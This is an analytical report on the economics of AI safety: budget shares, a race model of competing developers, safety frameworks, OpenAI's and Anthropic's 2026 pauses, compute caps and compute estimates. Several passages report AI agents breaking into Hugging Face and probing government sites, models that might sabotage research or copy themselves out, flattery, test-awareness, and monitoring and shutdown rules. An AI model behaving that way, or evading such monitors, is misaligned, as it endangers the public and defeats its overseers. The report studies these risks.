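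Testing before public release can come too late to catch dangers from a company's internal use of a model. OpenAI said its outside testers finished only after staff across the company had started using the model. It acknowledged that a model with strong hacking skills could be dangerous at that stage if it also tended to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems. OpenAI now runs software that monitors its internal coding agents and alerts staff to suspicious actions.

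Going back to six months of testing would put a single developer at a commercial disadvantage. If training recipes become twice as efficient every year, as Patel and Han's results suggest, a rival could match the model with about 30% less compute by the time testing ended. Six months is also most of a model's best-selling period, judging by Anthropic's revenue.

### Proposed minimum shares

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use.

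Anthropic spent an estimated $5.9 billion or more on R&D compute in the first half of 2026. Spending a third of that on safety would take about $2 billion every six months, not counting staff. Its expected investment in evaluation with Accenture comes to $100 million every six months. To reach a third, OpenAI would have had to spend about $1.7 billion on compute for safety in 2024. Neither company publishes enough to show how far it was from a third.

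A developer can meet a fixed share by relabelling other work as safety work. Larch could go from 1% to 7.4% this way without hiring anyone or running one more test. A stricter definition of safety work would prevent some relabelling, but it might discourage useful work that falls outside it, such as better security.

A fixed share also doesn't account for the different mixes of people and chips that safety projects need. Someone who develops a theory of how agents behave may need almost no compute, while a team that trains large models to study deception needs a lot. Because Anthropic's compute is growing faster than its staff, a constant share of both would give each safety researcher more chips every year, whether or not they had good experiments to run.

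A percentage also doesn't show how much safety work a developer does in total. A third of Z.ai's $216 million R&D compute budget would be $72 million, and Anthropic could spend more than three times that with 2% of its own. Whether that is enough depends on how dangerous Anthropic's models are, which a percentage doesn't measure.

Supporters can reply that safety researchers need protection when chips are scarce. A minimum share is crude, but managers can't bargain it away each quarter, which is a good argument for having some kind of minimum. A minimum set in staff and chip-hours, with a published list of the work that counts, would be easier to enforce than a third of "R&D" and harder to meet by relabelling other work as safety. It would still need to rise regularly as models became more capable.

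### The race model

Developers may give safety too few resources even if all of them would prefer to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this can happen in a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

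Score = c − s

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. After a disaster, everyone gets 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with taking risks. At μ = 1, a team with no skill that drops every precaution can just match a completely safe team with the highest possible skill.

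Take two teams, Larch and a rival called Alder, with e = 1 and μ = 1. Suppose first that neither knows its own capability or the other's. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its choice, both choose s = 0.5. If Larch lowered its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 51%. A win is worth 0.5 to Larch and a loss is worth nothing, so it would gain 0.005. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, it would now have an extra 1% risk of disaster, which costs it 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel out. The general solution is

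s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or complete safety if this is more than 1. With two teams the risk of disaster is 50%.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues find that each then chooses

s = c ÷ (e × (n − 1) + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. For Larch and Alder, that is half their capability. The more capable team wins, and the better of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages two-thirds. Its average safety level is therefore one-third, and the risk of disaster rises to 67%. Even a team with the highest possible capability is no safer than before, and every weaker team takes more risk.

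If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead:

s = lead ÷ e

Suppose Larch's capability is 0.8 and Alder's is 0.6. The highest safety level Larch can choose without letting Alder win is 0.2, which gives Larch a score of 0.6. Alder can't beat that even with no precautions. If Larch chose 0.3, its score would be 0.5, and Alder could win with a safety level just under 0.1. Alder would prefer that small chance of success to none, so Larch has to cut its safety back to 0.2. The average lead is one-third, so the risk of disaster is again 67%.

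The table applies the paper's formulas to this case and four others.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Teams know only their own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

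In Armstrong and colleagues' model, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. They call this result surprising, but the case of Larch and Alder helps explain it. A team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close, has a reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

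More teams usually mean more risk. With five teams the average lead is only one-sixth, so when every team can see who is ahead, the leader has less room for caution. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, moving from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

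### Testing the assumptions

Nobody knows how to measure a real developer's safety level or μ, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The useful results are about which direction an effect goes, and some of those depend on assumptions that fit today's developers badly.

The race model covers a single race, but real developers release new AI models every few months and the lead changes, as it did when Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026. A developer that loses one round can win the next, so it has less reason to risk everything. An accident could also drive away its customers for years. But repeated rounds can increase the risk if each developer responds to the other's shortcuts with slightly bigger ones, which Armstrong and colleagues describe as a ratchet.

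In the model, only the winner's precautions affect the chance of disaster, but millions of people use AI systems from several developers at once. If Larch and Alder both released AI with a safety level of 0.5, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 75% instead of 50%.

In the model, the teams also know exactly how dangerous their choices are. Real developers have to guess, and some are more optimistic than others. The team that most underestimates the danger will take the fewest precautions, which also makes it more likely to win. The model probably understates the risk in this respect because it omits this effect.

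The most questionable assumption is that safety always slows a team down. Each unit of safety, s, lowers the score by one unit, with no allowance for any benefit to customers or researchers.

### Safety as an advantage

Many people at AI companies would say that safety work makes a better product. Businesses won't give an agent access to their systems if they can't trust it to follow instructions. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that it had made the model too flattering. The company cited this to the Future of Life Institute as an example of its emergency response, but an assistant that agrees with everything is also a bad product for anyone who needs honest advice.

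The race model can include this with one extra number, v, for the part of safety's cost that comes back as a better product:

Score = c − s + v × s = c − (1 − v) × s

Dividing the score by 1 − v doesn't change who wins, so this is the same race with μ raised to μ ÷ (1 − v). If half of the cost comes back (v = 0.5), μ goes from 1 to 2. For Larch and Alder at e = 1, the risk of disaster falls from 50%, 67% and 67% to 0%, 33% and 42%, the values in the last row of the table. If all of the cost comes back, every team chooses complete safety and the race does no harm.

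The two views therefore differ on the size of v, which probably varies between kinds of safety work. Customers notice when an agent deletes their files, so preventing that is profitable. They can't easily tell whether a developer has reduced the chance of a rare catastrophe from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A developer guided by sales could do excellent work on preventing file deletion and very little on preventing catastrophes.

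Safety measures can also reduce sales. Some users presumably enjoyed the flattering version of GPT-4o, and misuse filters will sometimes block legitimate requests.

A separate argument is that safety research requires frontier models. OpenAI monitors its coding agents with one of its strongest reasoning models, because a weaker one might miss what they are doing. Some problems may also appear only in capable models. Outside testers now check whether models can recognise that they are being tested, which would have made little sense for a model that could barely hold a conversation. If researchers can study such problems only in frontier models, a company that wants to solve them has a reason to keep building those models.

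This argument has some merit, but it supports access to frontier models more than building them. OpenAI already gives some outside testers a version of its models without the usual safety training. Researchers elsewhere could do much more with longer access, without their employers having to buy gigawatts of computing capacity. But a developer's own researchers have an advantage in studying how a model changes during training, since outsiders usually see it only near the end.

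### Evidence that would separate the two views

If safety mainly slows developers down, they are likely to test less when rivals are close. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 and much less time testing models it released when competition was stronger, which fits this prediction but also fits OpenAI's explanation that automation saved time. To distinguish between the two explanations, outsiders would need to know how many tests of each kind OpenAI ran and which ones it dropped. The shorter schedule did little harm if OpenAI ran all the old tests faster, but competition is the better explanation if it dropped the slow ones.

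Developers could also measure part of v directly. They could finish training one pretrained model with and without a particular safety measure, then compare the two versions on ordinary work and with customers. The results would probably vary by measure, and they would show which kinds of safety need a rule or a budget to protect them because customers won't pay for them.

The best test of the claim about frontier models would be to repeat safety research on models of different ages and sizes. If methods developed on last year's models usually work on this year's, safety researchers can do a lot without early access to the newest models. If the methods often fail, researchers need that access.

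Developers' statements to investors are weaker evidence, but they are easier to get. A company that expected safety to win customers would have good reason to emphasise it when selling shares. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as playing down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Lawyers tend to make such documents cautious and dull, so the prospectus may reflect how companies write for investors more than what Anthropic's managers believe.

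Changes in developers' promises are stronger evidence. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits, in some cases citing what competitors might do. A developer that expected to gain at least as much from caution as it lost would have no need to make its caution depend on competitors.

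## Delaying or limiting growth for safety reasons

A developer that has promised to pause for safety reasons may have to stop a project after it has paid for the chips, hired the staff and told investors what revenue to expect. If it takes the promise seriously, it has to plan for the time and money a pause would require.

### From a threshold to a stop

Developers publish these promises in safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they must have before they train a model further or release it. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and describes its original approach as "conditional, or if-then, commitments". If a model reached a certain level of ability, for example at helping someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have certain safeguards in place.

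Suppose Larch, the invented developer, sets its threshold at the ability to break into an ordinary company's network without human help. It tests each new model for this ability during training and again before release. If a model reaches the threshold, Larch must delay the release until it has both filters that block such attacks and security good enough to stop thieves from copying the model.

Larch's planners can treat this like any other possible delay. Suppose the next model has a 40% chance of reaching the threshold, the safeguards take eight weeks to build, and the model would earn $50 million a week more than the one it replaces. The expected loss from the delay is 0.4 × 8 × $50 million, or $160 million. If Larch can build the safeguards during training for less than that, it should, even though it may never need them.

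The same $160 million gives Larch a reason to find that the model hasn't reached the threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one justification Anthropic gave for rewriting its policy was that a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. Weak testing can lead to the same finding, because a tester who gives a model poor tools or too little time may wrongly conclude that it is below the threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists an intention to test models at their full ability among the elements these policies share.

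### What the frameworks require

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches "High" until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require, but top management can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

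OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is a separate document for the company's legal duties, such as those under the European Union's AI Act. It explains that the older framework also covers practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI can change those practices whenever it likes.

Under its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of its thresholds, called critical capability levels. A safety case is a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. The company also reviews one before large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

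Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to less than it used to. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had to reduce the risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The third version, published in 2026, splits this commitment into recommendations for the whole industry and a list of safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt itself. Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on several developers and one company can't control it. According to GovAI, Anthropic also argues that if it stopped alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

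In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define the tests for its fourth level of risk before training a model at the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that the company may have abandoned this promise, one of its earliest, when it released Claude 4 Opus. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its compliance might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules.

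Each company can defend such a clause, but if every developer will hold back only when the others do, all of them can keep going and cite one another as the reason. Still, all the large delays of 2026 came after these changes, so a weaker promise doesn't prove that a company will never stop.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had slowed its training. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen the closed environments in which models train and to extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold longer, while staff ran smaller ones to check the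 models' behaviour.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many other jobs had to wait until OpenAI moved them to better-protected environments, and that it moved safety and alignment work first.

OpenAI also adopted a rule for stopping a run. Its monitoring software reads signals inside a model as the model produces each token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine what the model did. Fortune (2026) reported that staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run. This rule is much easier to enforce than a promise to pause when risks become too high, because it sets a deadline and makes stopping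 the default.

The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That could slow OpenAI down more than the pause did. If the monitoring covered all research and the number of chips stayed the same, researchers would have about 17% less compute for their own work. By Tadepalli's formula, progress would be about 8% slower, or four weeks over a year. The actual effect is smaller because OpenAI monitors only some of its work this way.

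In early September, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the whole industry would slow down. A few days later, Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to arrange a joint pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

OpenAI voluntarily paused again from September 20 to October 1, stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months. It was broader than the August pause, which did not stop evaluation.

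During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. The company hopes this documentation will eventually be as thorough as the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, but admits that new abilities make AI harder to assess.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection. If its monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, it stops the job automatically. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

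### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In August, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, but by September Dario Amodei had changed his position. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The essay warned that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, according to Downes (2026).

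On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights (parameters). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

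Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The wait interrupts that process by preventing a new model from immediately working on its successor. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic's. The Straits Times saw the gap as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals.

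| Developer | Dates | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release |
| OpenAI | From before August 18, with no end date given then | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run |
| OpenAI | September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
| Anthropic | November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Pretraining of the next model |
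| Anthropic | 14 days after training each new frontier model | Use of that model in capabilities research |

Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Those steps may hurt the company more than the pretraining delay, because they restrict the use of finished models.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much work stopped. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on their later training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Neither had any evidence about what Anthropic's chips were doing. Anthropic has agreed to give METR evaluators access much like an employee's, and they may be able to find out.

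### How much the delays slow progress

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

The delay has a small effect because Anthropic postponed one training run without stopping its research. Its researchers can keep running experiments and use what they learn when pretraining starts in January. They mainly lose six weeks of help from the new model. As a rough check, if that model would have made their research 6% faster than existing models do, six weeks without it would set them back by 6% of 42 days, or two and a half days. With a 20% speedup, the setback would be more than eight days.

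A short waiting period does more in Lifland's estimates, as long as the developer applies it to every new model.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. In practice, a developer could dispute which models are new enough to count. Nobody has yet observed AI taking over AI research, so these estimates are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting exact dates.

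The total delay over several generations of models is less than the sum of the waits. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach extreme capabilities. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, three times the four weeks in Lifland's estimate. Lifland's figure is probably lower because researchers can continue with the previous model while they wait. Häggström considers even 84 days hopelessly short, and compares Amodei's proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

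Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes that with the right choices, developers can make the risks "very small", and opposes a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose its benefits. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, in which case the difference between 14 days and 90 hardly matters. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

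### What six weeks costs

Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. A quarter has 13 weeks, so six weeks of all its compute costs

$5.6 billion × 6 ÷ 13 ≈ $2.6 billion

That is the most that idle chips could have cost Anthropic in six weeks at that rate of spending. The real figure is much lower because the company kept serving customers and its researchers could use the chips that would have trained the new model. The table shows how the cost falls as the share of chips affected gets smaller. It assumes that R&D takes two-thirds of the compute and uses Denain and Wu's estimates of the shares for final runs at MiniMax and OpenAI.

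| Compute affected for six weeks | Second-quarter spending | Third-quarter spending |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $2.6 billion | $4.6 billion |
| All R&D | $1.7 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Final runs, at 22.6% of R&D | $390 million | $690 million |
| Final runs, at 9.6% of R&D | $170 million | $290 million |

Even the figure in the bottom row is too high if the chips did other useful work. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because it was short of compute. Any suitable chips freed by a pause could therefore have served paying customers.

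A postponed run can also use better training recipes. If recipes double in efficiency every year, as Patel and Han's results suggest, a six-week delay makes the same chips about 8% more effective. The developer therefore recovers some of what it lost by waiting, though a rival that starts later can use better recipes too.

Lost sales can cost more than idle chips. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, or $7.8 billion per six weeks. If the next model would have raised revenue by a third, releasing it six weeks late would cost $2.6 billion in sales, as much as leaving every chip idle for those six weeks at the second quarter's rate of spending. Some customers might also switch to a rival and never come back. If those customers accounted for 5% of Anthropic's revenue, it would lose $3.4 billion a year.

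Delayed growth could cost OpenAI far more than idle chips. Its two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Leaving every chip idle for that long would cost $3.4 billion, based on the $50 billion that Greg Brockman expected the company to spend on compute in 2026. But OpenAI plans to raise its annual revenue from $36 billion to $350 billion by 2030. If the pauses delayed all of that growth by 25 days, the company would lose 25/365 × $314 billion, or about $21 billion in revenue, by the end of the decade. If they delayed it by only three days, roughly Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's six weeks, the loss would be $2.6 billion.

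How much ground a developer loses by delaying depends on whether its rivals slow down too. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would erase half of it if nobody else slowed down. OpenAI had just lost 25 days of some of its own work, so Anthropic may have fallen behind by less than six weeks.

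### Limits that apply to everyone

A shared limit would remove much of this competitive disadvantage. This is consistent with the race model, in which a leader has less reason to cut its precautions if its rivals can't overtake it. On the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each stage, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further, and the stages would change as people became more confident about safety. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal doesn't specify the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

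OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which comes directly from a model's loss:

Perplexity = e^loss

A model with a loss of 1.39 has a perplexity of 4, which means its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. At a loss of 0.69, perplexity falls to 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would bar developers from going below a set perplexity unless they showed that their safeguards were good enough. Developers would all have to use the same test text and correct for differences in how models split text into tokens.

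Measuring perplexity takes little compute, and developers can do it when pretraining ends, before they teach the model to act as an agent. But how long developers would take to reach a perplexity limit depends heavily on how fast loss is falling. At the rate OpenAI's figures show until early 2026, they would take almost five years to reach a limit 10% below the best current perplexity. At the faster rate since then, they would take about eight months.

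Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. He objects to using perplexity as the limit because it misses much of what makes a model capable, developers could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

Ivanov's comparison of models with equal pretraining loss supports the first objection. A developer could also easily game the limit, for example by leaving out training text that resembles the test. The model would then score badly on the test but remain just as good at programming.

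The objection about reinforcement learning is the most serious for safety. A developer that had reached the limit could use its remaining chips to train the model to complete tasks, which makes it more capable without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore steer developers towards this kind of training, which had just caused trouble for OpenAI and which its August pause concerned. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests, which partly answers Kaplan, but the limit would then depend heavily on those tests.

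Lifland prefers a cap on the compute a developer may use for AI research. A cap doesn't require measuring capability, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a safety case. It would also reduce revenue less than idling the chips, because the developer could use the rest of its capacity to serve customers. But recipes would keep improving. By Tadepalli's formula, halving research compute slows progress by only about 27%, so a cap would have to be strict to cause a long delay.

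### Limits in law

A voluntary agreement fails if one developer refuses to join or quietly breaks it. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes this criticism of the outside monitoring that Amodei compares to bank supervision. Banks obey their supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR can't do. Karpf also points out that Amodei's concerns weren't strong enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

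Amodei agrees that the industry needs laws. The November essay calls for risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside companies, a waiting period for using new models in AI research, and government power to block the training, internal use or public release of dangerous models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's insistence that these rules be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas and companies still liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

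In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to a legal limit on growth. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not start until about July 2028, by which time developers will have ordered compute for 2029.

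Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the politics to change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, though the White House may respond coolly. Developers therefore have to plan for legal limits without knowing whether or when they will come. A law that capped research compute could leave developers with too many chips, especially if they had signed take-or-pay contracts.

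Rules in one country would also leave foreign developers free to continue. OpenAI has promised to argue for compatible international ways to decide when development should slow or stop. In June, Anthropic asked developers to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their own successors, according to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

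### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's S-1 gives shareholders little reason to expect the company to slow down on its own for long. Mowshowitz reads its business plan as depending on using AI to build better AI. Waiting a long time to use new models in research would therefore delay what Anthropic has told investors it needs.

The company has made the same argument outside the prospectus. Downes quotes the company's view that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public discussion that is missing. This is a reasonable argument for coordination, but it is also convenient for a company that is selling shares, because it makes continuing without a pause look responsible.

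Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks in the month its shares began trading. The shares had fallen below their $83 issue price the week before Amodei announced the delay, but were up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading that day. Many things can move a share price in one morning, so the rise is only weak evidence that investors approved, but it does suggest that they didn't expect the delay to do serious damage.

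### Do fixed payments make delay less likely?

Under a take-or-pay contract, a developer owes the same rent whether it trains a model in November or in January, so the contract doesn't in itself make a delay more expensive. A more flexible contract might not save money. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI will require 90 days' notice to cancel, so the company couldn't cancel that capacity for a six-week pause.

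Fixed payments matter when a developer needs revenue from its next model to make them, as Larch did at the end of Year 2. Anthropic's finances are much safer. Its contracted payments average about $1.4 billion a week over the first year, but its existing models bring in nearly that much, and it has about $213 billion to draw on.

A pause is riskier for OpenAI because its plan depends on outside money and very fast growth. Investors who see a pause as a sign of trouble could ask for better terms or refuse to invest. Yet OpenAI stopped work twice in 2026, and held its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer. Its spending plans didn't rule out a short pause after a serious incident.

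The evidence that money discourages longer delays is less direct. Anthropic chose a 14-day wait after recommending 60 to 90 days, and both companies have weakened their promises to stop. Competition alone could explain these decisions, because a developer that owned its chips outright would still worry about losing customers to a faster rival.

Contracts may add to that pressure. Some of Google's promised investment depends on Anthropic's revenue, so a long delay could reduce both Anthropic's sales and its access to new money. No public evidence shows that these terms influenced the decision to wait only 14 days.

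A delay will be harder for Anthropic to afford later because its contracted payments increase. They average about $8 billion every six weeks during the first year covered by its November filing, and about $13.5 billion every six weeks from late 2027 to the end of 2030. The later figure excludes anything the company has yet to order.

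## Estimating a developer's compute from outside

A cap on research compute would work only if inspectors knew how much compute each developer had. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its total capacity over time, and it gave the figures in gigawatts, not chips. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of five developers in September 2026 and published its calculations, so readers can see which estimates rest on disclosures and which rest largely on guesses.

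### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. It apparently rounded to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, so the true figure could be up to 50 megawatts higher or lower. Epoch AI measured the bars in OpenAI's chart, but their heights matched the rounded labels, so they gave no extra precision. An error of 50 megawatts is less than 3% of 1.9 gigawatts, though it would be 25% of the 0.2 gigawatts OpenAI reported for 2023.

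The estimate depends more on what OpenAI meant by power. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the figure covers only the computing equipment, which is how technology companies usually quote capacity. Otherwise it includes cooling and electrical losses, and Epoch AI divides it by a number between 1.1 and 1.7 to remove them. Epoch AI also allows for a mistake in OpenAI's total, with a likely range from 10% too high to 20% too low. After these adjustments, the median is 1,950 megawatts.

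Epoch AI then works out which chips used that power. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia had sold between half a quarter and two quarters earlier. It divides the added power between chip types according to each type's total draw.

A simplified version needs only two types. An H100 server draws 1,275 watts per chip, and Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which makes about 1,450 watts. The newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts on the same basis and counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's simplified mix there are 148 chips of the H100's generation for every 100 GB200s. Those 248 chips draw 424 kilowatts and count as 401 H100-equivalents, or about 945 per megawatt:

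1,900 megawatts × 945 ≈ 1.80 million H100-equivalents

The full model's median is 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. This is a little lower than the simplified result, partly because the full model includes older A100 chips, which do less computing per watt. Splitting OpenAI's growth by year clearly shows the effect of newer chips.

| Period | Power added | H100-equivalents added | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
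|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2023 | 200 megawatts | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 400 megawatts | 283,000 | 708 |
| 2025 | 1,300 megawatts | 1,357,000 | 1,044 |

Epoch AI gets the range by running the model many times with randomly drawn inputs and reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Most of the spread comes from the possible error in OpenAI's total, the allowance for other equipment, and the delay between sale and use. Each can move the result by roughly 15% in either direction. If OpenAI's figure included cooling, the result would fall further. For example, dividing 1.80 million by 1.4 gives 1.29 million, near the bottom of the range.

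### A check from spending

Epoch AI's second method starts from reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because spending was rising, OpenAI was paying more at the end of 2025 than its average for the year. If spending grows by a steady factor of g a year, then

year-end rate = year's total × ln g ÷ (1 − 1/g)

OpenAI's spending grew 2.4-fold, which gives a year-end rate of about $24.5 billion a year. At $1.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, that would pay for 1.64 million H100-equivalents running all 8,760 hours of the year. Epoch AI calculated the same median from a range of prices and growth paths. The estimate would be 1.86 million at $1.50 an hour and 1.40 million at $2.

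The two medians differ by only 6%, which is good evidence that the power figure isn't badly wrong. With only a million H100-equivalents, OpenAI would have been paying about $2.80 an hour for each, far above the market price for long contracts.

But the match is closer than such an imprecise method would usually produce, since the spending estimate has a 90% range of 1.14 million to 2.41 million. The methods also aren't fully independent. Epoch AI read OpenAI's gigawatts as computing equipment alone partly because that reading agreed with the spending estimate, so the agreement can't also be used to test the reading. Both methods probably leave out chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, and neither can detect chips that OpenAI rented but left idle.

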